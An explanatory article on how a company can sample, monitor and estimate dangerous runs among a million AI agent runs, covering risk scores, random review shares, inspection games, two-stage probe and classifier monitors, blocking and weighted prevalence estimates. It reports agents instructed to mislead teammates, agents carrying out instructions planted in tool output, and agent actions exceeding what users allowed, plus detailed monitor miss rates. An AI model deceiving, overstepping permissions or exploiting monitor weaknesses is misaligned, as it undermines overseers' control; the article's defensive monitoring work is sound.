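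The researchers instructed 20 percent of the agents to mislead the others, which reduced accuracy on a set of logic questions from 92 to 39 percent. Checking 40 percent of the possible points brought accuracy back to 86 percent with the program's placement and 82 percent with random placement, at almost the same cost. On a task of proposing research ideas, the program's placement scored 0.90 and random placement scored 0.82, compared with 0.38 without checks. Choosing the points carefully helped, but random checks achieved most of the recovery.

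For a company, the more useful result may be that returning to agents that had gone unchecked for a while mattered at least as much as concentrating on the influential ones. When Wang and colleagues removed the time since the last check from the weight, the score on a third set of tasks fell from 0.82 to 0.76. When they instead removed the number of dependent outputs, it fell to 0.79. More checking also produced more false alarms. In teams with no misleading agents, the auditor raised them in about 5 to 6 percent of cases when it checked 40 percent of the points, and in 12 to 16 percent when it checked them all.

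These tests involved far more bad behaviour than the company expects, and the checks interrupted work in progress, so they are little help in finding 20 dangerous runs among a million finished ones. But where a run's structure shows how far an error could spread, a company can use that information without predicting which agent will go wrong.

### Why inspectors keep their choices random

In the cases so far, the dangerous runs have not depended on how the company checks. But some people, such as an employee who uses an agent to commit fraud, change their behavior in response to checks. Mathematicians study this situation using inspection games, which *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes as models of an inspector and a party that may want to break a legal obligation. Ideally, the inspection scheme leads that party to comply.

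*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives formulas for an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover. In the smallest case, the inspector can visit a plant once in two months. The plant's owner gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 if caught. If the inspector always comes in the first month, the owner can violate the rules in the second and gain 1 every time.

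The inspector does much better by choosing at random, with a one-third chance of visiting in the first month and a two-thirds chance in the second. An owner who violates in the first month gains 1 with probability two-thirds and loses 1 with probability one-third, for an average gain of one-third. An owner who waits can safely violate in the second month only if the inspector has already come, which happens one-third of the time, so the average gain is again one-third. The second month needs the higher chance because the owner can see whether the visit has already happened.

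The inspector can do even better by announcing these odds in advance and committing to them. Under von Stengel's assumptions, the owner then complies as long as any inspections remain. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this advance commitment "leadership" in *Inspection games*. A company can therefore publish its sampling rates, provided it keeps secret which runs it will pick and reads the runs it picks.

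A fixed rule doesn't deter people whose runs it leaves out, and reading a small random share of those runs may not deter them much either. If someone gains g from a violation that goes unread and loses L if the company reads it, the violation leaves them worse off on average only when the chance of reading is above g / (g + L). With the 9,000 + 1,000 split, the company reads about 0.1 percent of ordinary runs, so L would have to be about 950 times g. It reads 18 percent of risky runs, so for those L would only have to be about five times g.

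Deterrence is therefore a reasonable argument for random checks on people, who may lose a job over a small fraud, but a weaker one for random checks on agents. The theory assumes that whoever is being checked weighs the odds of being caught and wants to avoid the penalty. That may not describe an agent that breaks a rule because it is trying to finish a task.

### How large should the random share be?

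The random share is the part of the review budget that a company uses for runs picked by chance, whatever their score. In the running example, these runs are drawn only from the ordinary ones. Drawing from all runs would make little difference, since 95 percent of the sample would still be ordinary.

The random share is an inefficient way to catch dangerous runs. If the score works, moving 1,000 readings from risky to ordinary runs reduces catches by 0.36 a month. If the score misses all 20 dangerous runs, the move adds only 0.02. It would therefore increase the average number of catches only if the company were more than 94 percent sure that the score had failed. The random share is easier to justify if the company mainly wants to catch at least one dangerous run, because the last 1,000 risky readings add only one percentage point to the chance of doing so. A random share of 10 percent is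 then worth having if the probability that the score has failed is above about one-third.

The better argument for reading some runs at random is that it can reveal a large problem that the score misses. If a faulty update caused 500 dangerous runs among the ordinary ones, reading 1,000 ordinary runs at random would give a 41 percent chance of finding at least one that month. Reading 2,000 would raise the chance to 65 percent, and reading 5,000 to 93 percent. The runs read this way also provide examples for improving the score and help measure what it misses.

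The company should therefore think of the random share first as a number of runs, then as a percentage. By the rule of three, if 1,000 sampled ordinary runs are all clean, the month could still contain up to 2,850 dangerous ones. If samples of that size stay clean for a year, the bound falls to about 240 a month, provided the agents and their work have not changed. For a small operator that can read only 200 runs, a 10 percent share would be 20 runs. If all 20 were harmless, as many as one ordinary run in seven could still be dangerous.

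How the company spreads the random share also matters. Suppose that all 20 dangerous runs come from a new agent that completes 2,000 runs a month. A random sample of 1,000 ordinary runs would include about two of that agent's runs and have a 2 percent chance of catching a dangerous one. If the company has 20 kinds of agent and reads 50 runs of each, the same 1,000 readings would have a 40 percent chance. The disadvantage is that agents with many runs get a smaller share of the reading. If the dangerous runs came from an agent with 200,000 runs a month, reading 50 runs of each kind would lower the chance from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. A sensible compromise is to read a minimum number of runs from every kind of agent and distribute the remaining readings in proportion to how many runs each kind completes.

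*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) also sets aside part of the investigation budget for exploration, but points out that random selection wastes some of it on transactions the model already classifies with confidence. It suggests choosing cases the model is uncertain about, or mixing these with random ones. Choosing uncertain cases is probably a more efficient way to improve a score in areas where its weaknesses are known. But it would not help find a new behaviour that the score confidently rates as harmless, so the time for reading them should come from the targeted part of the budget.

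For a company like the one in the example, an even split seems reasonable while the score is new. It catches at least one dangerous run in 85 percent of months if the score works, and it gives nearly the best possible estimate of the total. Once the score has found dangerous runs for several months and the random sample has turned up few or none that it missed, the company could reduce the random sample's share of reading time to between 10 and 20 percent. It should raise that share again after a major change to its models or tools, when the score's past success is least informative. These percentages are judgements. The closest evidence for 10 percent comes from tax returns, where the problem was thousands of times more common.

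## Is it better to skim every run or to read a few closely?

Every way of splitting the review budget described so far leaves about 990,000 of the company's million runs unread. A risk score can pick out suspicious runs from a few recorded facts, but it doesn't compare an agent's actions with its instructions. With two-stage monitoring, the company could use a cheap AI model to make that comparison for every run, then closely read only the runs the model flags.

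### Two passes over a million runs

Let p be the base rate, and let the first pass have recall r₁ and false-positive rate f₁. The share of all runs that it flags is:

q = p × r₁ + (1 − p) × f₁

If there are N runs, skimming costs c₁ per run and close reading costs c₂, then:

cost = N × (c₁ + q × c₂)

recall = r₁ × r₂

Here r₂ is the share of dangerous runs that the close reader recognises, out of those the first pass sends on. The whole system's recall can't exceed r₁, because nobody rechecks a run that the first pass clears.

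Suppose the skim has 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate. It flags 18 of the 20 dangerous runs and about 10,000 harmless ones. At one cent per skim and one dollar per close reading, the company pays $10,000 to skim every run and about $10,000 to read the flagged ones closely. If the close reader recognises every dangerous run among those flagged, the company catches 18. Spending the same $20,000 on close readings of random runs would catch 0.4 on average, so skimming first catches 45 times as many.

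These prices are somewhat high. At the prices calculated earlier, 0.3 cents for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 24 cents for Claude Fable 5.2, both passes together would cost about $5,400.

The first pass doesn't have to be very good. If the close reader is equally good on flagged and random runs, two-stage monitoring catches more for the same money whenever:

r₁ > q + c₁/c₂

The right-hand side is the share of all runs that random close reading could cover with the same money. In the example, that share is 2 percent, so a first pass that recognised only one dangerous run in 20, or 5 percent, would still do better than random reading. But the first pass would be useless against any kind of harm it never flags.

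The risk score from the previous section is harder to beat because it costs almost nothing. It puts 18 of the 20 dangerous runs in a group of 50,000 risky ones, and spending $20,000 on close readings of runs from that group would catch 7.2 dangerous ones on average.

The company could also skim only the 50,000 risky runs. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the score, this costs $500 and flags about 16 dangerous runs and 500 harmless ones. Reading the flagged runs closely costs another $516, for a total of about $1,000. Skimming every run costs $19,000 more and catches about two more dangerous runs. But runs that look risky to fixed rules probably look risky to a model too, so the risky group may produce more false alarms. If it produced all 10,000, the cheaper plan would cost about $10,500. That plan would also miss any new dangerous behaviour that the score doesn't detect.

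### Small changes in the false-positive rate

Almost all the runs that the first pass sends on for close reading are harmless, so its false-positive rate largely determines how much reading the second pass requires. In the table, the first pass always catches 90 percent of the dangerous runs.

| False-positive rate | Runs flagged | Cost if the company reads all of them | Dangerous runs caught if it reads only 10,000 of them |
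|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,018 | $11,000 | 18 |
| 1% | 10,018 | $20,000 | 18 |
| 2% | 20,018 | $30,000 | 9 |
| 5% | 50,017 | $60,000 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 100,016 | $110,000 | 1.8 |

With a fixed budget for close reading, a rise from 1 to 2 percent halves the number of dangerous runs caught. The figures in the last column apply if the company picks flagged runs at random. It would catch more by starting with the runs that looked most suspicious in the first pass.

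A company can lower the false-positive rate by raising the threshold at which the monitor flags a run. Naagarajan and Streif recommend setting this threshold according to how many alerts staff can handle. But raising it also lowers recall, sometimes severely. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor that predicted whether an agent would carry out an instruction planted in a tool's output. The monitor ranked a random harmful attempt above a random harmless one 92 percent of the time. But with a threshold meant to give false alarms on at most 5 percent of tasks, it detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once.

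Thresholds may also perform differently on new work. In the same test, thresholds meant to give false alarms on at most 10 percent of tasks gave them on 19 to 20 percent. A similar doubling would move the company from the second row of the table to the third. A false-positive rate is easy to recheck because almost any randomly chosen run will be harmless. Justifying a threshold for a 1 percent false-positive rate takes at least 299 harmless examples, according to a formula in Gao that works like the rule of three. Measuring recall is much harder because it requires dangerous examples, which is one reason to test a pipeline with known bad runs.

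The false-positive rate in the cost formula is also per run, but many monitors check each step separately, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of steps. It grows more slowly in practice than it would if the checks were independent, because false alarms tend to cluster in the same runs. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a data-leak monitor with a nominal flag rate of 5 percent per tool call. If the flags were independent, about 69 percent of runs would have at least one, but only 59 percent did. To keep the false-positive rate at 1 percent per run over 50 independent checks, a monitor could flag only 0.02 percent of harmless steps.

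Real leaks made up 24 percent of the calls the leak monitor flagged. In the company's case, only one flagged run in 557 is dangerous, even though the assumed monitor is quite good. Tests usually contain far more dangerous behaviour than real traffic does, which makes flags look more reliable than they would be in real use. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore reports recall at a fixed false-positive rate, a measure that doesn't change with the base rate.

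### When both readers miss the same runs

The example so far assumes that the close reader recognises every dangerous run. If its recall is also 90 percent, the number caught depends on whether it misses the same runs as the first pass. If the two sets of misses are independent, the company catches 16.2 dangerous runs on average. If the close reader would miss only the two runs that the first pass missed, the company still catches 18, because those two never reach the close reader.

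In this arrangement, the company therefore catches no fewer dangerous runs when both monitors miss the same ones, but those misses are harder to discover. A company can check its first pass by closely reading some of the runs that the first pass cleared. If the close reader misses the same kinds of harm, it will find nothing wrong, and the company will overestimate how well the first pass works. If half of the 20 dangerous runs involve a new kind of harm that neither monitor recognises, the company will catch 9.

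If two monitors both read every run and either can raise an alarm, they catch fewer dangerous runs when their misses overlap. With 90 percent recall each, they would catch 19.8 of the 20 dangerous runs on average if their misses were independent, but only 18 if they missed the same ones. Two models from the same family with similar instructions seem especially likely to share misses.

Monitors can become less accurate on long records, both when skimming and when reading closely, so recall measured on short runs may overstate recall on the longest ones.

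### Two-stage systems in practice

The current first pass that needs the least computing is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The model has already done most of the computing, so the probe adds very little. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a probe needs about a millionth of the computing of a separate language model. Anthropic has since built probes for its chat products, as described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), and so has Google DeepMind, as described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check on a coding agent's actions that uses a language model in both stages.

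| System | Tested on | First pass | Share sent to the second pass | Computing saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Mostly chats and medical texts, with one synthetic set of tool requests | Probe | 40% in one comparison | Same accuracy at a third to a half of the cost |
| Cunningham and colleagues, early version | Chats | Small language model | About 10% | 5.4 times cheaper than their single classifier |
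| Cunningham and colleagues, production version | Chats | Probe | 5.5% | About 40 times cheaper than their single classifier |
| Kramár and colleagues | Requests to a chatbot | Probe | 8% | About 50 times cheaper than a language model for every request |
| Anthropic's auto mode | Agents' actions | One-word answer from a language model | 8.5% of harmless actions | No figure given |

McKenzie and colleagues' probe screened for conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it found 43 percent of them, compared with 55 percent for the best language model. If the probe did equally well on the company's dangerous runs, it would flag 8.6 of them. That is fewer than half as many as in the worked example, but the total cost would also halve because the first pass would be almost free, so the number of dangerous runs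 caught per dollar would be nearly the same.

This system sent the language model the cases with probe scores closest to the median, which makes sense if half of the cases are positive, as in these tests. When only one run in 50,000 is dangerous, the runs near the median are almost certainly harmless, so the company should send the highest-scoring runs instead.

Cunningham and colleagues built systems that stop Claude from giving out information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An earlier system, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. The team first replaced it with a more accurate but more expensive classifier, then put a model about a third as expensive in front of it as a filter. This cut the system's cost by a factor of 5.4, though a more efficient second stage alone accounted for a factor of three.

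The filter then used about 77 percent of the remaining compute, which matches the formula. If a full check takes one unit of compute, filtering every request takes one-third of a unit per request, and fully checking a tenth of the traffic adds an average of one-tenth. The next step was therefore a filter that needed less compute. Using a probe reduced compute by a further factor of eight, and the system flagged only 0.05 percent of requests in a month of real chat traffic.

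These results don't include a recall figure that the company could use. A harmful answer got past the best probe in about 1.4 percent of about 7,000 test conversations designed to extract such information. This doesn't mean that the probe's recall was 98.6 percent, because some of the other attempts would have failed without any monitor. The production system averages the scores from its two stages, with slightly more weight on the probe's, rather than letting the second stage overrule the first. In tests, combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers, whose scores agreed more with each other.

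Kramár and colleagues' tests come closest to the figures in the worked example. Their probe, which detects requests for hacking help, missed 8.6 percent of short harmful requests and flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary ones, though it missed many more harmful requests in some harder tests. Their system accepts the probe's result when the score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends the rest to a language model. The system made slightly fewer errors than the language model alone, but the margins of error were wide. The team didn't test the system on agent runs or on the model's own replies.

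Auto mode is the only system in the table that its developers tested on real agent actions. It checks an action before the agent carries it out. The first stage gives only a yes or no, with no written reasoning, and is biased towards blocking. The second stage runs only if the first stage's answer is to block, and it reasons step by step. Both stages read mostly the same text, so the second can reuse much of the first's computation.

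On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first stage flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the full system blocked 0.4 percent. But on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had allowed, the first stage missed 6.6 percent and the full system missed 17 percent. The second stage cleared about 95 percent of the false alarms, but also about 11 percent of the dangerous actions that reached it. With only 52 cases, the full system's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. On 1,000 synthetic data leaks, the full system missed 5.7 percent.

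In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. In the sales-report run, a monitor likewise has to decide whether "Please get it going again", a request to fix the report, covers using an administrator's password.

Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning or the tools' results. Adding these made it worse at recognising actions that went too far, perhaps because a shorter record is easier to judge. In the payment run, however, the classifier would miss both the document with the two-signature rule and the reply "awaiting second signature". It would need the rule from another source, such as its own instructions.

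AI control studies how to use AI models safely even if they might act against their operators. One paper in this field, *Combining Cost-Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (Hua et al., 2025), presents methods for combining several monitors under a fixed budget.

### When a close reading is worth its price

A close reading of a random run costs c. The chance that it finds a dangerous run is the base rate p times the reader's recall r. If finding one averts a loss of L, the reading is worth its price on average when:

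c < p × r × L

If reading a run costs $1, one run in 50,000 is dangerous, and the reader catches 90 percent of the dangerous runs it reads, then L must be more than $50,000 / 0.9, or about $56,000, to justify reading runs at random. The $48,000 in the payment example is less than that, even if the company could recover all of it. The break-even loss falls to about $13,000 with Claude Fable 5.2 at 24 cents a run, and rises to $2.8 million with a person at $50 a run.

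A first pass changes p because the close reader no longer reads a random sample of runs. Each type of reading in the table has 90 percent recall and costs $1.

| Which runs the close reader gets | Chance that a run is dangerous | Averted loss needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 1 in 50,000 | $56,000 |
| Runs flagged by the first pass | 1 in 557 | $620, or about $1,240 including the cost of skimming |
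| Runs cleared by the first pass | 1 in 495,000 | $550,000 |

The last row shows why reading cleared runs is a poor way to catch harm. The company should still read some of them to check the first pass, but it should count this work as testing.

The same formula can set the threshold for the first pass. A run is worth reading closely if its chance of being dangerous is above c / (r × L). If finding a dangerous run prevents a $10,000 loss, the threshold is 1 in 9,000. This calculation needs realistic probabilities, but many monitors give scores that can only rank runs.

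The company also doesn't know how often its runs are dangerous. If there were only 2 dangerous runs a month instead of 20, the break-even loss would rise to about $560,000 for random reading and about $12,000 for two-stage monitoring. Two-stage monitoring could therefore be worthwhile even if the company had overestimated the number of dangerous runs tenfold.

Building a monitor also costs money. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) gives a break-even formula for a probe that stops failing agent runs early to save computing. The formula divides the one-time cost of data and training by the net saving per run. If there is no net saving, the monitor never pays for itself. The company can do a similar calculation by counting averted losses as savings. If each catch averts $5,000 and the close reader has 90 percent recall, two-stage monitoring averts $81,000 in losses a month and costs $20,000 to run.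 The company would then recover a set-up cost of $100,000 in less than two months.

### Harm that can't be undone

L includes only the loss that the company can still prevent when someone reads the run. If an agent has published customers' medical records, even a perfect reading the next morning can't make them private again. L is then zero, so by the break-even formula, reading the run isn't worth any price, however large the harm was.

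Many harms fall between these extremes. A bank may be able to stop a payment within hours, and the company can replace an exposed password before anyone misuses it. If the part of a loss that can still be prevented halves every day, a company that reads all its runs at the end of each week can prevent about 20 percent of the loss on average. This raises the break-even loss for random reading from $56,000 to about $270,000. Reading at the end of each day prevents about 72 percent, which lowers the break-even loss to $77,000. A cheaper monitor that runs immediately may therefore be worth more than a better one that runs weekly.

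Reading a run after it has done harm can still prevent later harm. If reading one run reveals a fault that would have caused 20 similar runs next month, the losses from those 20 runs belong in L, even if the first loss is permanent.

To prevent the first harm, a monitor has to act before the agent completes the harmful step. Pramod and colleagues measured how much time this leaves in about 6,200 simulated agent conversations, counting messages from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until the tool call that completed the harm. The median was 10 messages for one of the two kinds of misuse they studied and 2 for the other. In the kind with the longer window, all the monitors were poor at raising their first flag within it, even though some were very good at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones. A monitor that works well for later review may therefore be a poor choice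 for blocking.

### What blocking costs

Blocking makes the agent wait for each check, whereas later review doesn't delay it. If a check takes two seconds and a run has 20 actions to check, the run takes 40 seconds longer. This hardly matters for a task that runs overnight, but a person waiting for a reply will notice it. Auto mode saves time by not running the classifier on actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, or on edits inside the project folder, which users can review and reverse with version control.

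False alarms do more harm when they block an action than when they arise in later review, where each one costs the company a dollar and disturbs nobody. A false block interrupts useful work. At auto mode's rate of 0.4 percent per harmless action, about 8 percent of harmless runs with 20 checked actions would have at least one false block. If every block ended the run, the company would lose 77,000 harmless runs a month to stop at most 20 dangerous ones.

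When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent why and lets it look for a safer way to continue. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. *Pre-Crime for Agents* recommends a stricter threshold for stopping a run than for sending a single call to review, because a single flag can stop the whole run.

A strict gate can badly disrupt ordinary work. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, had a small model check an agent's actions in 949 test runs that contained planted malicious instructions. A strict gate reduced the share of runs in which the agent carried out those instructions from 4.7 to 0.4 percent, but it blocked 78 percent of tool calls and lowered the share of tasks the agent completed from 25 to 18 percent. A more lenient gate blocked 12 percent of calls and hardly affected the agent's work, but the agent still carried out the malicious instructions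 in 3.2 percent of runs, a reduction that could have been due to chance.

Ray also found that blocking changed what the agent did next. Of 389 tasks run both with and without the strict gate, the agent carried out the planted instructions in 34 only when the gate was off, and in 5 only when it was on. With the lenient gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Testing a monitor on old records can't reveal this effect, because nothing blocked the agent in those runs. A company that wants to block actions with a monitor therefore needs to test it by running its agents with the monitor switched on.

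Companies often ask people to approve risky actions, but people who get frequent requests can start approving them out of habit. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which tests monitors for agents that do security work, treats this approval fatigue as a harm caused by false alarms. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of them. Testers refused about 17 percent of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

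The testers worked in a mock environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the gap is so large that asking a person about every action looks like a poor safeguard. Anthropic does recommend that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, Willison wrote that he was unconvinced by AI-based protection because its decisions can vary. He prefers fixed limits on which files and network connections an agent can use. These limits add little delay and apply every time, but they can't be used to check whether a permitted action suits the task. They work best alongside a monitor, because a mistake by the monitor can't let through an action that the limits block.

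The company can keep false blocks low by checking in advance only the actions that it can't easily undo. Suppose again that 50,000 of its runs, including 16 of the 20 dangerous ones, can move money or change permissions, and that each has one such action. With auto mode's error rates, checking just those actions would cause about 200 false blocks a month and stop about 13 of the 16 dangerous runs before they did any harm. The company can let the agent do everything else without interruption, then skim the finished run within hours and closely read whatever the skim flags.

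## Can a deliberately uneven sample still show how often something happens?

Reading mostly risky runs catches more dangerous ones, but it makes danger look more common than it is. With the 9,000 + 1,000 split, 90 percent of the runs the company reads are risky, compared with 5 percent of all its runs. The company can correct for this because it set the inclusion probabilities itself.

### Counting each find by the runs it stands for

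The company reads 18 percent of its risky runs, so each one stands for 1/0.18, or about 5.6, risky runs. It reads one ordinary run in 950, so each of those stands for 950. To estimate the month's total, the company adds up these weights for the dangerous runs it found:

estimated total = Σ 1/π_i

Here π_i is the inclusion probability of run i. This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, published in 1952. The company would check a dangerous run among the ordinary ones in only one month out of 950. In that month the run would add 950 to the estimate, and in the other 949 it would add nothing. It therefore adds 1 on average, as every other dangerous run does, so the average estimate equals the true total even if the risk score is inaccurate.

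In the earlier case, with three finds among the risky runs and none among the ordinary ones, this gives the same estimate of about 17. One additional find among the ordinary runs would raise the estimate to 967.

With two dangerous runs among the ordinary ones, that will happen about once in 475 months, or 40 years. The estimate will be almost 50 times too high in that month and will average 18, slightly too low, in the others. The method is right on average, but the company won't use it for long enough for these errors to balance out.

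If the company selects each run independently, the variance of the estimate is a sum over all the dangerous runs, found or not:

variance = Σ (1 − π_i)/π_i

The 18 dangerous runs in the risky group contribute 82 to this sum, and the two in the ordinary group contribute 1,898, which is 96 percent of the variance. The square root of the total is the standard error of 44 given earlier for this split.

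The company can't calculate this figure because it doesn't know about the runs it missed. The usual estimate uses only the dangerous runs that were found and divides each term by π_i once more. With three found, all among the risky runs, it gives a standard error of about 9 and a 95 percent interval from 0 to 34. This looks much more precise than it is. If the ordinary runs contained 200 dangerous ones, the company would still find none of them in 81 percent of months and would report the same interval. It should therefore report the two groups separately, as about 17 dangerous runs among the risky ones and, by the rule of three, between 0 and 2,850 among the others.

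Uneven weights also make the sample's other estimates less precise. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For this sample it is about 1,100, so the company's 10,000 readings would estimate something unrelated to risk, such as the average length of a run, about as well as 1,100 readings picked with equal probability.

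### Runs that the company could not have picked

If the company read only risky runs, the ordinary ones would have an inclusion probability of zero, and 1/0 is undefined. The formula would still produce a number, because it includes only the dangerous runs the company found. That number would average 18 whether the ordinary runs contained two dangerous ones or 2,000, and the company couldn't tell which from the sample.

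An unknown chance of selection causes a similar problem. If an overloaded recorder drops some of the longest runs, long runs had a lower chance of selection than the company thinks, and the company will give too little weight to the ones it reads. The company therefore needs to record each run's chance of selection when it chooses which runs to read.

Software tracing has a standard way to do this. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* defines a span's adjusted count as the inverse of its sampling probability, which is the same weight. As in Dapper, a sampler compares each trace's random number with a threshold, but here it keeps the traces with higher numbers. At a sampling rate of 25 percent, the threshold is three-quarters of the way up the range, and each span kept counts as four. The software stores the threshold with the span, so an analyst can calculate the weight later. OpenTelemetry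 lists reliably estimating the number of spans as one use of this information.

The shared random number also keeps the weights correct when several programs sample the same traffic. Suppose one program keeps 25 percent of traces and a later one keeps 10 percent. Both compare the same number with their thresholds, so 10 percent of traces are kept by both, and each counts as 10 traces. If each program drew its own number, only 2.5 percent would be kept by both, and each would count as 40.

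OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* specification leaves the adjusted count undefined for spans that were not kept by chance. The tail-sampling policy described earlier keeps every run with an error and a random 25 percent of the rest. Its sample is still easy to correct, because runs with errors were certain to be selected. The company counts each of the 20,000 runs with errors once and each of the 245,000 others four times, which adds up to the full million. But if an employee saves a run because it looked odd, nobody knows how likely it was to be selected. The company should keep that run for its investigators and leave it out of the estimate, unless the random draw also picked it.

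### How Pinterest measures harmful content

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used weighted samples every day for over a year to estimate prevalence, the share of a day's views that went to content that breaks a given policy. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The team found that user reports correlate only weakly with prevalence, which makes them a poor substitute.

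The system gives each item a weight for selection:

weight = views × (risk score + ε)

The small constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero, and new items without a score get the day's median score. A program draws a random sample in proportion to these weights, and an AI model compares each selected item with the written policy. The program then divides each result by the item's chance of selection. The risk score affects which items the program selects, but not how the model labels them.

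In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn in proportion to views alone. In a simulation where the score was made much less accurate, the interval was 63 percent wider, but the average estimate was off by only 0.2 percent.

Relying too heavily on the score made the estimate less precise. In the same simulated population of 300,000 items, where about 0.5 percent were violations, using the score made the interval 46 percent narrower than ignoring it. Using the fourth power of the score raised violations to 20 percent of the sample, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A few items with very small chances of selection had such large weights that they dominated every estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend favouring risky items only as much as needed to find enough violations.

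The weighting would also work for the company's agents, but less precisely than it does for Pinterest. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day in each policy area and can typically detect a change of 5 to 6.5 percent from one week to the next. By the team's approximation, that precision takes as much information as a simple random sample containing roughly 530 to 900 violations a day. The company's sample contains about three dangerous runs a month. Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with other evidence.

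More labels don't always help either. Dobi and colleagues attribute most of the daily variation in many policy areas to labelling decisions and changes in the mix of topics, and less to sampling error.

### When the monitor's mistakes outnumber the real cases

The estimates for the company so far assume a reader who makes no mistakes. If a monitor has recall r and false-positive rate f, and a share p of all runs is dangerous, then:

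share flagged = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

When the behaviour is rare, false positives distort the estimate far more than misses do. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, 0.1 percent of items break a policy, and the labeller catches 90 percent of those but also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless items. About half of the items it flags are therefore harmless, and the uncorrected estimate is 90 percent too high. With no false positives, the estimate would be only 10 percent too low.

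The company's dangerous runs are 50 times rarer than that. The first pass described earlier, with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate, flags 10,018 of the company's million runs. Counting every flagged run as dangerous would give about 500 times the true number. The correction gives the true count of 20, but only if the company knows the false-positive rate almost perfectly. The table shows what happens if the company assumes 1 percent and the actual rate is slightly different.

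| True false-positive rate | Runs flagged | Corrected estimate of dangerous runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99% | 9,918 | −92 |
| 1.00% | 10,018 | 20 |
| 1.01% | 10,118 | 132 |

The company would have to check about 99 million harmless runs, more than eight years of its traffic, to measure the false-positive rate with a standard error of 0.001 percentage points (10 runs in a million).

It makes more sense to read all the flagged runs closely and discard the false alarms. If 18 dangerous runs remain, the company divides by the recall of 90 percent and estimates 20 in total. An error in the recall then does limited harm. If the true recall were 60 percent, the correct estimate would be 30.

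Close readers make mistakes too, and the weights magnify them. If a reader wrongly calls one harmless run in a thousand dangerous, the 1,000 ordinary runs in the 9,000 + 1,000 split will produce one such mistake on average, which adds 950 to the estimate. A second reader should therefore check any ordinary run labeled dangerous before it enters the total. Similarly, when an estimate at Pinterest jumps enough to set off an alert, the system labels the same items again, and experts check the violations that contributed most to the jump.

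Error rates can also differ between risky and ordinary items, so rates measured on a convenient set of test cases may be wrong for the real sample. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by having people check a random part of the weighted sample.

### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference corrects a monitor without estimating its recall and false-positive rate separately. An AI model labels every run, and people label a random few. The estimate is the model's average over all runs, minus its average error on the runs that people checked:

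estimate = model's share − average of (model's label − human label)

Suppose the company wants to know how often its agents repeat a tool call for no reason. An AI model flags this in 12 percent of the million runs. People check 1,000 runs at random and find it in 100 of them. The model flags 125 of the same 1,000 runs, made up of 90 real cases and 35 false alarms. It overstates the rate in this sample by 2.5 percentage points, so subtracting 2.5 from 12 gives a corrected estimate of 9.5 percent.

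This estimate is more precise than one based on the human labels alone. The uncertainty comes mainly from the runs where the model and the people disagree, and they disagree on only 45 of the 1,000. Without the model, the company would need about 2,000 human labels to match that precision.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared prediction-powered inference with the Rogan-Gladen correction in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples, and it also did better in their simulations. But they assumed in the proof that the number of human labels grows with the rest of the data, so the result is little help if none of the labelled runs is dangerous.

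For the company's 20 dangerous runs, the same method does much worse than ignoring the model. The table gives the standard error of each estimate, in runs per million, when people label 1,000 runs chosen at random.

| Behaviour | True number in a million runs | Human labels alone | With the model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless repeated calls | about 100,000 | 9,500 | 6,700 |
| Dangerous runs | 20 | 140 | 3,100 |

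Among 1,000 random runs, the first pass raises about 10 false alarms, and people almost certainly find nothing dangerous. A sample with 9 false alarms gives an estimate of about 1,000 dangerous runs in the full million runs, and a sample with 11 gives about −1,000.

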